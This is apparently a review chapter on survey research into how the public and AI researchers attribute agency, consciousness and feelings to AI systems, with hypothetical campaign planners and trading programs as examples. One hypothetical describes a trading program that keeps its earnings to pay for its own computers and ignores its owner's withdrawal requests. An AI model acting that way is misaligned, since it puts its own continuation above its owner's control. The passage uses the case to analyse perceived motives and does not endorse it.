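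Factor analysis can only group the capacities that researchers ask about, so their choice of questions partly determines how many dimensions they find. Colombatto and colleagues chose 20 mental states to represent two dimensions and found two. Chen and colleagues drew their list partly from Weisman, Dweck and Markman and found three groups much like body, heart and mind. Ladak and colleagues asked only four questions about mental capacities. Participants' answers fitted the division into agency and experience, but no question covered memory or hunger, so the study could not have revealed a further dimension.

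The researchers also compared different things. Gray and colleagues grouped capacities that rose and fell together across their 13 characters. In the two studies of language models, the researchers compared people who were all judging the same kind of system, so two capacities go together if people who credit a language model with one also tend to credit it with the other. Two capacities could easily go together in one comparison and not in the other, so both sides in the dispute may be right about their own data.

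Chen and colleagues found that having intentions belonged to the emotional group of capacities, although it might be expected to belong with reasoning, as part of agency. The emotional group also included having free will, having thoughts, holding beliefs and being self-aware. The cognitive group included reasoning, doing computations, knowing things, remembering things and having intelligence. "Emotional" is therefore a misleading name for the low-scoring group, and something like "inner life" would describe it better. Participants readily credited language models with processing information, but much less readily with the capacities grouped with emotion.

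The campaign planner could score very differently depending on the scheme. On a list like Chen and colleagues', it would probably score well on cognitive capacities, because it remembers poll results and reasons about budgets. Ratings of whether it intends to get the candidate elected would count towards the emotional score, which would probably be low. The 26-entity study would average its ratings on two questions, planning and self-control, into one number. On the ten "intelligence" items of Colombatto and colleagues, choosing and deciding would raise its score, but so would memory and knowledge, which a database arguably has. A reader who sees only that the planner "scored 59 on agency" cannot tell whether people think it wants anything.

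An experiment suggests that the distinction between emotional and physiological capacities is real for AI systems, which supports using three dimensions rather than two, even though both capacities score near the bottom. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video of under five minutes that presented language models as potential companions. Others watched a video presenting them as machines or tools, or no video. The companion video raised the average for cognitive capacities, such as having intentions, from 4.5 to 5.0 and for emotional capacities, such as having feelings, from 1.6 to 2.2. The average for physiological capacities, which concern bodily needs, stayed at 1.1.

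### Whether ChatGPT is conscious

The best-known result on experience in language models comes from Colombatto and Fleming (2024), who asked a sample of US adults in mid-2023 how capable ChatGPT was of conscious experience. The lowest point on the scale meant that ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experiences, and about two thirds of respondents chose a higher point. The result is now dated, since it concerns ChatGPT as it was then, when many people had only just encountered it.

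The 2025 paper by Colombatto and colleagues used the same question, with data collected 13 months later. In that sample, 43 percent chose the lowest point, up from 33 percent. The newer participants had also done a quiz with advice supposedly from ChatGPT, half of them before rating ChatGPT's mind. The quiz is unlikely to explain the lower ratings, because those who did it first gave somewhat higher ratings for consciousness than those who did it afterwards. Two samples are still too few to establish a trend.

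In the newer data, 57 percent of participants attributed at least some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT, but the median rating was 6 out of 100 and the mean was 21.5. Saying that a majority "attribute consciousness" to ChatGPT makes participants who answered 6 sound much more convinced than they are, because they only declined to rule it out.

This helps explain why researchers describe the 2024 result in opposite ways. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* presents it as evidence that people over-attribute consciousness to language models. Dreksler and colleagues list it, along with the survey by Ladak and Caviola (2025), among surveys in which people were sceptical about current AI systems but did not rule out subjective experience in future ones. The sceptical reading seems closer to how most participants answered, although a minority gave high ratings.

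### Whether use makes people see more mind

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in the 2023 data, more frequent ChatGPT users attributed more experience to it. Using a chatbot may make people see a mind in it, or people who already see a mind in it may enjoy talking to it more. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

Another study by Jacobs and colleagues, which Ladak and colleagues summarise, offers some evidence that use affects these ratings. Participants rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing three short prompts and its replies. This result reflects a first impression and doesn't show what happens after months of use, when people have also seen the system make mistakes.

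The kind of conversation probably matters too. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more to make a language model seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. The same cue could raise one person's rating and lower another's. A campaign manager who gets only budgets and polling summaries from an AI planner would see few of these cues, however often she used it, while a lonely person chatting with Replika might see them every day.

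In the late 2024 AIMS surveys, the sample with more experience of AI perceived less mind in it and was less likely to think that sentient AI already exists. In this sample, recruited through Prolific, 64 percent said they had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of a more representative US sample. This doesn't fit the idea that using AI steadily makes people see more mind in it. But the two samples differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that use makes people more sceptical. A better test would give randomly chosen people a chatbot for several months and compare them with people who had no access.

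### The AIMS surveys since 2021

The longest run of comparable answers from the US public comes from the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 participants in total. In 2021, respondents attributed more mind to AI than the researchers had predicted, and by 2023 they attributed significantly more than in 2021.

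The survey also includes a direct question about whether any robots or AIs that exist now are sentient, with the answer options "yes", "no" and "not sure". Participants were told that sentience means the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. In 2021, 18 percent answered "yes". In 2023, about 20 percent did, and 10 percent thought ChatGPT in particular was sentient.

The latest survey wave with published results is from November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17 percent of 1,099 US adults said sentient AI exists, 45 percent said it does not and 38 percent were not sure. In a parallel sample of 1,510 adults recruited through Prolific, the figures were 11, 64 and 25 percent. The Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), so newer results should follow.

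Opinion on whether AI could ever be sentient hardly moved either.

| Is sentient AI possible? | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35% | 24% | 42% |
| 2024 | 35% | 25% | 40% |

The large group of people undecided about whether machines can feel stayed almost the same size between these two waves, although ChatGPT appeared in that time and hundreds of millions of people have since talked with systems that write fluently about feelings. Individuals may well have changed their minds in both directions, but each wave gives only totals, so the data would not show this.

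Perceived mind in AI systems rose between 2021 and 2023, but a person can come to see somewhat more mental capacity in these systems while remaining unsure whether any of them is sentient. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about trends across the waves.

### When people expect subjective experience

In the central survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities, which let people express more doubt than "yes", "no" or "not sure". They asked some respondents how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by each of three dates. They also asked how likely it was that such a system would never exist.

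| | AI researchers, median | AI researchers, mean | Public, median | Public, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists in 2024 | 1% | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| Exists by 2034 | 25% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Exists by 2100 | 70% | 61% | 60% | 58% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 29% | 25% | 37% |

For 2024, the means are much higher than the medians because most respondents gave very low probabilities and some gave high ones. The high answers fit with the AIMS result that 17 percent of respondents said sentient AI already exists. The researchers' answers about "never" are skewed in the same way. Half of them put the chance that machines will never have subjective experience at 10 percent or less, but others gave probabilities high enough to raise the mean to 29 percent.

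Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the public and AI researchers in when they expect AI systems to have subjective experience, though the public gave a significantly higher chance that this will never happen. Responses varied widely within each group. Estimates for 2100 had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points in both, so the similar medians do not mean that most people agree.

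The remaining respondents instead gave the year by which the chance of AI having subjective experience would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both groups gave medians of 2030 for a 10 percent chance and 2050 for a 50 percent chance. For a 90 percent chance, the median was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public. The 90 percent dates are hard to take seriously, because anyone who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that AI will never have subjective experience cannot name a year by which the chance that it does will be 90 percent. At least half of the public put the chance of "never" at 25 percent or higher, but respondents to this version of the question could not answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the dates too early.

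AIMS asked people to guess how many years from now robots or AIs will be sentient, and got much earlier dates. Pauketat and colleagues report that the US public expects sentient AI, along with other milestones such as superintelligence, within two to five years. Sentience requires subjective experience, so a guess of five years for sentience is inconsistent with the public's median of 2050 for an even chance of subjective experience. The samples differed, but the wording probably matters as well. People asked "how many years from now" are not prompted to consider whether AI will become sentient at all, while people asked for a probability have to think about both whether and when.

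### Experts on digital minds

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed specialists in digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) about their forecasts. Dreksler and colleagues say their own results broadly agree with that survey and with surveys of philosophers. The shared view is that current AI systems probably lack subjective experience, but future ones may have it. Ladak and Caviola's findings about the public are similar.

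The agreement is reassuring in that specialists on digital minds have thought about the question far more than most AI researchers or members of the public. But people who think machine consciousness is impossible have little reason to specialise in it, so a survey of specialists may overstate how widely the possibility is accepted. This was less of a problem in the central survey because its invitations were neutral.

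## What people count as agency

Someone who says a campaign planner "has agency" may mean that it gets results, that nobody supervises it, that it wants something for itself, or that it could have chosen differently. Psychologists who measure perceived agency usually fix the meaning in advance by asking about planning, self-control or memory. Dreksler and colleagues also asked AI researchers and the public which capacities agency requires, and the two groups gave noticeably different answers.

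### Four meanings of the word

The least demanding meaning of agency is the ability to achieve goals. The governor's planner has agency in this sense if it can win votes and find another way to win them when its first plan fails. It doesn't matter who chose the goal or whether the planner cares about it.

Whether a system acts without supervision depends as much on the people around it as on the system itself. Planning software works under supervision if it sends every advertisement to the campaign manager for approval, but not if the manager switches off the approval step and goes on holiday.

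Having motives of one's own depends on where the goals come from. The planner works for this candidate because her campaign paid for it, and it would have done the same work for her opponent. A volunteer who knocks on doors because she wants the local school reopened has a motive of her own, and she might quit if the candidate stopped supporting the reopening.

Choosing freely requires more than having a motive of one's own. A hungry dog that steals a sausage has its own motive, but many people would doubt that it freely decided to steal.

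Philosophers have theories that correspond roughly to these meanings. Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it together cause her action. On this account of intentional action, the planner that wins votes is an agent only if it also has something that counts as wanting votes and something that counts as believing that advertisements win them. People disagree about whether a goal stored in software counts as a desire.

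*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) defines a minimal agent as something that is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and acts by standards that arise from its own needs, such as staying alive. A bacterium swimming towards sugar can qualify, but the planner does not, however many votes it wins, because it has nothing at stake in the election. The participants who rated an ant above ChatGPT on agency may have been using a similar standard.

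Engineers often call a system autonomous when it works unsupervised, but for philosophers autonomy means governing oneself. Many philosophical accounts build on Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt held that a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. A drug addict who hates his craving but gives in to it has a motive but does not act of his own free will. An AI planning system could be autonomous in the engineering sense, running unsupervised for months, without evaluating its own goals.

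### What agency requires, according to the central survey

Dreksler and colleagues opened their survey by randomly assigning each respondent one of three words, "agency", "consciousness" or "sentience", and asking which of eight capacities are required for it. Respondents could choose any number of capacities. About 190 AI researchers and 270 members of the public answered for each word. Each cell below gives the percentage of researchers who chose the capacity, followed by the percentage of the public.

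| Capacity and its definition | Agency | Consciousness | Sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and awareness: perceiving and being aware of the world | 76 / 74 | 65 / 87 | 73 / 77 |
| Motivation and action: having and acting on desires, preferences and other motivational states | 71 / 69 | 50 / 59 | 54 / 54 |
| Intelligence: achieving goals in a wide variety of environments | 66 / 66 | 52 / 53 | 46 / 53 |
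| Self-awareness: being aware of oneself as an individual | 54 / 71 | 79 / 88 | 69 / 83 |
| Free will: forming intentions and freely making decisions | 50 / 72 | 49 / 59 | 46 / 65 |
| Subjective experience: having experiences that feel like something from a single point of view | 27 / 45 | 53 / 51 | 55 / 49 |
| Valenced experience: experiencing positive states like pleasure or negative ones like pain | 25 / 43 | 32 / 53 | 40 / 59 |
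| Emotions: having and experiencing emotions | 23 / 43 | 36 / 61 | 47 / 68 |

Similar shares of the public and AI researchers, between two thirds and three quarters, said that an agent must perceive the world, have desires and act on them, and be able to achieve goals. The public was about 20 percentage points more likely than the researchers to require each of the other five capacities, a gap roughly twice the margin of error for groups of this size. On average, members of the public chose 4.8 capacities for agency and researchers chose 3.9.

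Both groups chose perception and awareness most often, although Dreksler and colleagues group it with the experiential and social capacities rather than the agentic ones. People may have understood the label differently. A planner that reads polling data perceives the world in the sense that it takes in information, but "being aware" can also suggest consciousness.

Researchers separated agency from experience more sharply than the public did. Twenty-seven percent of researchers said agency requires subjective experience, about half the share who said consciousness or sentience does. Among the public, 45 percent said agency requires it, 51 percent said consciousness does and 49 percent said sentience does, and the differences were not statistically significant. The public did separate agency from emotion, which 43 percent considered necessary for agency and 68 percent for sentience. About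 half of the researchers said free will was necessary for each of the three, while the public required it more often for agency than for consciousness or sentience.

Only about half of each group said that consciousness requires subjective experience, though philosophers commonly treat the two as the same thing. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that respondents may use the words differently from philosophers, may not have grasped the idea from the short definitions, or may not have thought hard about them. A fuller explanation of subjective experience came only later in the survey. The 27 percent is therefore an unreliable measure of how many researchers think agency without experience is possible. These problems affect the comparison between agency and the other two words less, because everyone read the same definitions.

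Three of the eight capacities correspond fairly well to meanings of agency. The intelligence item covers achieving goals, the motivation and action item having motives, and the free will item choosing freely. But the free will item also includes forming intentions, so a respondent who thinks a machine could intend to win an election without freely deciding anything has no clear way to answer it.

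None of the eight capacities covers acting without supervision. Dreksler and colleagues instead included something like it in their description of AI, telling the public that AI systems can do tasks or make decisions "without explicit human instructions". The public was therefore given independence from instructions as part of what an AI system is, and was not asked to judge it. The word "autonomy" appears later, in a question about rights, where it means acting freely and not being under the control of others. That wording combines free choice with lack of supervision.

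### When people expect AI to have each capacity

Dreksler and colleagues then asked for the earliest year in which at least one AI system would more likely than not have each capacity. The possible answers were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". The 2034 columns below include people who answered 2024.

| Capacity | Researchers, by 2034 | Public, by 2034 | Researchers, never | Public, never |
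|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 88% | 86% | 1% | 6% |
| Perception and awareness | 84% | 62% | 2% | 18% |
| Motivation and action | 70% | 49% | 6% | 27% |
| Subjective experience | 59% | 54% | 12% | 24% |
| Self-awareness | 45% | 42% | 14% | 31% |
| Valenced experience | 42% | 28% | 21% | 47% |
| Free will | 40% | 38% | 25% | 35% |
| Emotions | 35% | 24% | 26% | 52% |

Both groups ranked intelligence first, though perception was a close second among researchers. Fifty-nine percent of the public thought an AI system in 2024 was more likely than not to have intelligence, compared with 40 percent of researchers. The definition required success in a wide variety of environments, so a program that only plays chess would not count. Researchers may have applied that condition more strictly.

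Seventy percent of researchers expected a machine with desires by 2034, while 59 percent expected one with subjective experience. Among the public, slightly fewer people expected desires than subjective experience. Many people may think of desires as feelings. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people who credited language models with intentions also tended to credit them with emotions. AI researchers often train systems to maximise a numerical reward, and some may count that as a preference. That could be why 26 percent of researchers thought an AI system in 2024 probably already had motivation and action, compared with 14 percent of the public.

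Dreksler and colleagues tested the differences between the groups by comparing average answers. For motivation and action, the averages were 2.10 among researchers and 2.63 among the public. These figures match the percentages if 2024 counts as 1, 2034 as 2, "2100 or later" as 3 and "never" as 4. This scale treats "never" as a later date, and those answers account for most of the gap. Without them, the averages are 1.98 and 2.13, so the groups disagree mainly about whether machines will ever have desires, and much less about when.

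The averages for free will were 2.75 and 2.86. On its own, this difference would be barely statistically significant. But Dreksler and colleagues compared the groups on dozens of questions, and some differences will appear significant by chance. After they corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, the difference on motivation and action was still significant, but the one on free will was not. The survey therefore gives good evidence that the groups disagree about whether machines have motives, but not that they disagree about whether machines have free will.

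The answer options were coarse. A respondent who expected machines to have free will in 2060 had to choose between 2034 and "2100 or later". The share expecting a capacity by 2034 may therefore include some people who had a somewhat later date in mind.

### Language models' own goals and motives in 2023

A machine could act on preferences that someone gave it, so even a confident forecast of "motivation and action" leaves open whose motives people imagine. A one-off supplement to the AIMS survey asked about this more directly. From May to July 2023, 1,099 US adults rated how far the language models of that year, such as ChatGPT, had the capacity for each of 14 things, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report the averages, of which these are the most relevant:

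| Capacity | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 57.7 |
| Being friendly with humans | 51.4 |
| Controlling themselves | 45.0 |
| Seeking power | 44.1 |
| Having their own motivations | 42.8 |
| Deciding their own goals | 41.6 |
| Having feelings | 31.9 |

The average for "their own motivations" was 42.8, but these participants gave fairly high ratings to everything. Even their average for feelings was well above what Colombatto and colleagues found for ChatGPT a year later, in a different kind of sample. The order of the items is therefore more informative than the levels. People saw less self-chosen purpose in language models than analytical ability, but more than feeling. Ratings of "their own motivations" also varied widely (the standard error implies a standard deviation of about 30 points), so an average near the middle of the scale doesn't mean that most people chose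 the middle.

In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) used factor analysis to see which of the 14 ratings went together. Seeking power, having their own motivations and deciding their own goals formed one group, with loadings of .86, .85 and .74. Reasoning and getting along with humans formed another, and feelings and emotions formed a third. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people distinguish having motives from being capable, even if they would use the word "agency" for both. The result differs from Chen and colleagues' result for intentions, perhaps because the AIMS supplement had three questions about self-direction, enough to form their own group.

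"Controlling themselves" loaded more strongly on the factor for being rational and friendly (.50) than on the one for self-direction (.32). The phrase could mean either holding back or running without human control, and the loadings suggest that participants mostly took it to mean holding back, as a polite and sensible person does. If so, we can learn little from the agency scores in the 26-entity study, which rest partly on self-control, about whether people think AI systems have aims of their own.

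"Deciding their own goals" is ambiguous too. The governor's planner might decide on Monday to raise turnout in one county and on Tuesday to win over farmers in another. It sets these intermediate goals itself, but only because they help elect the candidate. A participant who gave ChatGPT a high rating may have meant that it sets goals like these, or that it has a purpose nobody gave it.

Separating the meanings of agency also matters when studying how threatening people find AI. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw more mind in language models tended to feel less threatened by AI. But the study measured perceived mind by averaging all 14 items, most of which concern reasoning or good relations with humans. The average could hide an opposite pattern for power-seeking, since people who think a system seeks power may well feel more threatened by it. Pauketat and colleagues recommend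 studying how power-seeking and other self-directed capacities relate to fears about AI autonomy.

These ratings date from mid-2023, when participants were judging chatbots that mainly answered questions, so they don't show how people would rate a system that carries out a long task by itself. Anthis and colleagues also report an older item that asked to what extent "the average AI" has intentions. The average answer in 2023 was 4.04 on a scale from 0 to 10, not significantly different from 2021. However, that comparison ended soon after ChatGPT appeared.

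### Two campaign planners and two trading programs

Suppose a wealthy donor gives a second campaign planner a budget but no instructions about what to support. It chooses to get a rural hospital reopened and backs the candidate for governor most likely to do that, who is also the first planner's candidate. The two planners might buy the same advertisements. Both achieve goals and can work unsupervised, but only the second seems to have a motive of its own.

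Two trading programs could be hard to tell apart if both turn $10,000 into $1 million with the same trades. One then pays the money to its owner. The other moves it to an account that pays for the computers it runs on, and ignores its owner's requests to withdraw the money. The second program comes closer to minimal agency as Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde describe it, because it acts to keep itself running.

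| System | Achieves goals | Acts without supervision | Has motives of its own | Chooses freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner working for a candidate | Yes | If the campaign lets it | No | No sign of it |
| Planner that picks its own cause | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Unclear |
| Trading program that pays its owner | Yes, in one field | If the owner lets it | No | No sign of it |
| Trading program that keeps the money | Yes, in one field | Yes | Apparently | Unclear |

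Behaviour alone can show only that a system appears to have its own motives. The developer of the hospital planner may have told it to find the issue that polls best, in which case it chose its cause by following her instructions. The owner of the hoarding program may have told it to reinvest everything and forgotten to write an exception for withdrawals. Changing the instructions would be a better test. If the donor tells the planner to drop the hospital and campaign for a new road, and it switches at once, the hospital was probably never its own cause. If it keeps campaigning for the hospital, it may have a motive of its own, or it may have a fault.

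The origin of a motive doesn't settle whether it is the agent's own. People get their motives from genes, parents and advertising, and we still call those motives theirs, so a machine's motives could be its own even if they all come from its designers and its training. On Frankfurt's account, it depends on how the agent relates to the motive. The hoarding program would have to want to be moved by its urge to hoard, and a bank balance is no evidence that it does.

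The tasks in the central survey don't distinguish between the members of either pair. The word "help" in the campaign item suggests that the system works for someone, but doesn't rule out a system planning for a cause of its own. The wealth item doesn't specify who gets the money. One respondent may have pictured a program making its owner rich, and another a machine that owns a fortune. If both thought the task requires no subjective experience, their answers are the same.

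The standard of success, matching a skilled human, makes the problem worse. Both members of each pair could do equally well on the natural measures, votes and money. The items therefore concern achieving goals, and we can't tell from an answer of "does not require subjective experience" whether the respondent thinks a machine could want power or money without feeling anything.

Some respondents apparently didn't think that helping to run a campaign or accumulating vast wealth requires agency. Among the public, 45 percent said that agency requires subjective experience, but only 33 percent said that helping to run a campaign does, and 20 percent said that accumulating vast wealth does. Anyone who thinks that agency requires subjective experience but getting rich doesn't must also think that getting rich doesn't require agency. The figures imply that roughly a quarter of the public holds this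 view about wealth, and about an eighth about campaigning. Among researchers, the three figures were 27, 20 and 10 percent, so the gap is clear for wealth but could be due to chance for campaigning. These estimates are rough, because respondents saw the fuller definition of subjective experience between the two questions, which may have changed some people's answers.

A small change to the survey would show whether a program's motives affect people's answers. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that the trading program gives its profits to its owner, and the other half that it keeps them for purposes it chose itself, with everything else the same. If more people in the second half said that the task requires subjective experience, the difference would come from the program's motives, not its skill at trading. Researchers could run the same experiment with a planner that either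 serves a candidate or chooses its own cause.

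## Whether seeing agency leads people to see experience

The neighbour from the first section thinks that persuading voters takes real empathy. Suppose the governor's AI planner wins her a close election, and experienced consultants agree that no human strategist would have done better. Unless he can find fault with the planner's work, the neighbour has to accept either that the planner has real empathy or that persuading voters doesn't require it.

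### From success to feeling in three steps

His difficulty comes from a short argument:

1. Helping to run a campaign as well as a skilled human requires subjective experience.
2. This planner helps to run a campaign as well as a skilled human.
3. So this planner has subjective experience.

Anyone who accepts the first two steps must accept the third, but someone who is sure that the planner feels nothing can reject one of the first two instead. The neighbour could reject step 1 and say that campaigning apparently never required empathy. Or he could reject step 2, perhaps because he suspects that the candidate's staff quietly corrected the planner's worst ideas.

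Only a third of the public accepts step 1 for campaigning, so most people don't face this choice. For those who do, the sensible response depends on how confident they were of each belief beforehand. Suppose two voters are both 80 percent sure of step 1, but one thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the planner feels anything and the other thinks there is a 50 percent chance. Both treat the two questions as independent.

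The planner's success rules out one combination: that the job requires feeling and the planner has none. The first voter had given that combination a probability of 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 percent. The other 24 percent covers three possibilities:

- the job requires feeling and the planner feels (4 percent)
- the job doesn't require feeling but the planner feels anyway (1 percent)
- the job doesn't require feeling and the planner feels nothing (19 percent)

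If success was equally likely under all three, she divides each figure by 24 percent to get her new probabilities. The chance that the planner feels is now 5/24, or 21 percent, and the chance that step 1 is true is 4/24, or 17 percent. The same calculation for the second voter gives very different results.

| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| First voter: campaigning requires feeling | 80% | 17% |
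| First voter: the planner feels | 5% | 21% |
| Second voter: campaigning requires feeling | 80% | 67% |
| Second voter: the planner feels | 50% | 83% |

The first voter should mostly give up step 1, while the second should mostly conclude that the planner feels. The first voter's 5 percent matches the public's median estimate for AI systems in 2024, so a typical respondent to the central survey who accepted step 1 would probably have been in her position. Both voters become more confident that the planner feels, so the planner's success is some evidence that it feels for anyone who thinks step 1 might be true. Their beliefs should change less if they suspect that the staff did much of the work.

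### How people respond when machines catch up

People may not reason like the two voters. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists who worked together at Stanford, became interested in the question when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports their impression that people discussing such milestones became defensive and turned to what AI still could not do. Monin said that with each advance, people objected that the machine was only mimicking and matching patterns. People who object this way are denying step 2, because they accept that the machine got the result but not that it really did what a human does.

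Santoro and Monin's experiments tested something slightly different. They listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, including using logic, remembering things and sensing temperatures. The other ten seemed distinctively human, including having desires, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed this division. Respondents saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive attributes. The researchers then asked about 800 people to read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and to rate how essential each attribute is to being human.

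People who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than people who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect". It appeared in further experiments, including one in which they simply told participants that AI was improving. They also expected reading about AI to lower ratings of attributes that machines share, but it did not lower ratings of logic.

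The AI effect is consistent with people giving up step 1, leaving campaigning and investing to machines, and putting more weight on love and friendship as what makes people special. But the experiments don't show that anyone reasoned this way, because an attribute can be essential to being human without being required for a particular job. The distinctive attributes also included culture and beliefs, so the effect is not specifically about feeling. In a summary published by the psychologists' society SPSP, Santoro and Monin say that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by new advances.

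Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, reports a different result from experiments with language models. After exposure to the models, people rated their own agency and experience more highly but were less inclined to think these capacities are uniquely human. This is compatible with the AI effect, since a person can regard feeling as essential to being human and still think other things might feel. Someone who no longer thinks feeling is uniquely human has one less reason to resist step 3.

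Jacobs also found that lonelier people attributed more experience to language models, but not more agency. The effect on experience depended on how much people had used the models before. So loneliness does not seem to increase perceived experience by making a system look more like an agent.

People may be more willing to accept step 3 when a system is skilled at handling emotions. *AI-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which people credited autonomous agents with a humanlike mind because the agents had social and emotional abilities. Participants then judged real people to be somewhat less human, apparently because they had begun to compare them with the agents. People can easily mistake a machine's skill at comforting them for feeling, whereas a program that trades shares doesn't give that impression.

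### Eyes, movement and interaction

Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011) propose in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* that people are disposed to attribute conscious states to anything with simple features such as eyes, distinctive movement and interactive behaviour. Under their AGENCY model, this disposition arises automatically, before people reason about the thing.

Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* explains that the model has two routes. On the fast route, the features lead a person to classify the thing as an agent, which inclines her to attribute many kinds of mental state to it, including pain. On the slow route, she thinks about whether it has those states and may overrule her first impression. For example, someone might flinch when a colleague kicks a robot dog, then remember that it is a machine.

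Arico and colleagues tested the model by having participants quickly answer yes or no to pairings of a thing, such as an insect, a plant or an artefact, with a mental property. Participants attributed conscious states only to the kinds of thing that typically have the simple features, and they took longer to deny conscious states to things of those kinds. Under the model, the delay is the time they needed to overrule a first impression that the thing can feel.

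Another possible reason for the delay is that it is harder to decide whether an insect feels pain than whether a spoon does. Things with eyes and distinctive movement also tend to be animals, so participants may have relied on what they know about animals instead of reacting to the features themselves. Robots help separate these explanations because a designer can give a robot eyes without making it an animal.

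Success at a task is not one of the features. Even if the governor's planner won ten elections, people would have little reason to see it as an agent in this sense if it communicated only through spreadsheets. Adding an animated face that looked at the staff and answered their questions should make them more inclined to see feelings in the planner, although it would win no more votes. A trading program on a distant server has none of the features. The scores of Jennie, the robotic puppy, also suggest that looking alive matters more than being able to plan.

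Knowing how a machine works may instead make people less likely to see experience in it. In *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged*, Adleberg argues that people who understand a system as a mechanism are unlikely to understand it as an agent, and that thought experiments about machine consciousness often discourage readers from seeing a mind by describing the mechanism. If so, AI researchers, who know the mechanism best, might be less likely than other people to think a chatbot has feelings.

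The AGENCY model is hard to test with ordinary surveys because reflection can cancel a respondent's first impression. If someone says that robots feel nothing after having a minute to think, that answer is not evidence against the model. For the same reason, the requirement judgements in the central survey reveal little about respondents' first impressions.

### Companies that intend but do not feel

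People often talk about companies as agents, although a company has no face and doesn't move. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz used companies to test whether ordinary people distinguish mental states that involve subjective experience from those that don't. Participants read sentences about a fictional Acme Corporation and rated each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences said that Acme believed, intended, wanted, knew or decided something, and five said that it had an experience, such as great joy or excruciating pain.

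Sentences saying that a company had states such as beliefs or intentions sounded much more natural to people than sentences saying that it had experiences. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people attribute some mental states to companies, but not those that require subjective experience. If they are right, people can see a good deal of agency in something without seeing any experience in it.

Sytsma and Machery offer a simpler explanation in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*. People may resist saying that Acme feels joy because a company can't do what joyful creatures do, such as smile, laugh or wag a tail. Sytsma and Machery repeated the experiment with students at the University of Pittsburgh. Another group of students rated sentences about behaviour. Some sentences described things that only an individual can do, such as eating a burrito, and others described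 things that companies do, such as suing a competitor.

| Sentences about Acme | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|
| Believing, intending, wanting, knowing, deciding | 5.2 to 6.6 | 5.6 to 6.5 |
| Joy, depression, pain, a sudden urge, a vivid mental image | 2.1 to 4.7 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| Behaviour of individuals | – | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Behaviour of companies | – | 6.2 to 6.7 |

The original pattern held up, but the students distinguished just as sharply between the two kinds of behaviour. They rated "Acme Corporation has insomnia" at 2.0 and "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" at 1.9. Low ratings for the sentence about depression could therefore reflect the belief that companies don't lose sleep or appetite.

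Knobe and Prinz had already asked whether people are less willing to attribute feelings to something whose body is unlike a human's. They described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan, make requests and complain when people got its requests wrong. Participants rated whether the chair could feel happy or sad at an average of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. Since a chair looks nothing like a person, Knobe and Prinz suggested that people may specifically resist attributing feelings to things made up of other agents. Sytsma and Machery reply that an enchanted chair is also an individual that behaves like one, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

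Another of Knobe and Prinz's experiments kept the company the same and added the word "feeling", which seemed to avoid the problem. "Acme is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 5.3, and "Acme is feeling upset" scored 1.9. But only the first sentence mentions what Acme is upset about. When Sytsma and Machery moved those words to the other sentence, "Acme is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 3.9 and "Acme is upset" scored 3.0. The order of the scores also reversed for a similar pair about regret. Neither reversal was statistically significant, and one of the regret sentences, "Acme Corporation regrets", sounds odd and would probably score low whatever people think about companies' minds.

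Their last experiment used properly matched sentences. Forty-eight students read about a stockbroker who explains depression as a drop in activity that gives time to reflect on mistakes, and says Acme is in such a state. "Acme Corporation is depressed" scored 4.1, and "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" 4.0. A sample of this size would probably detect a large difference but could easily miss a moderate one.

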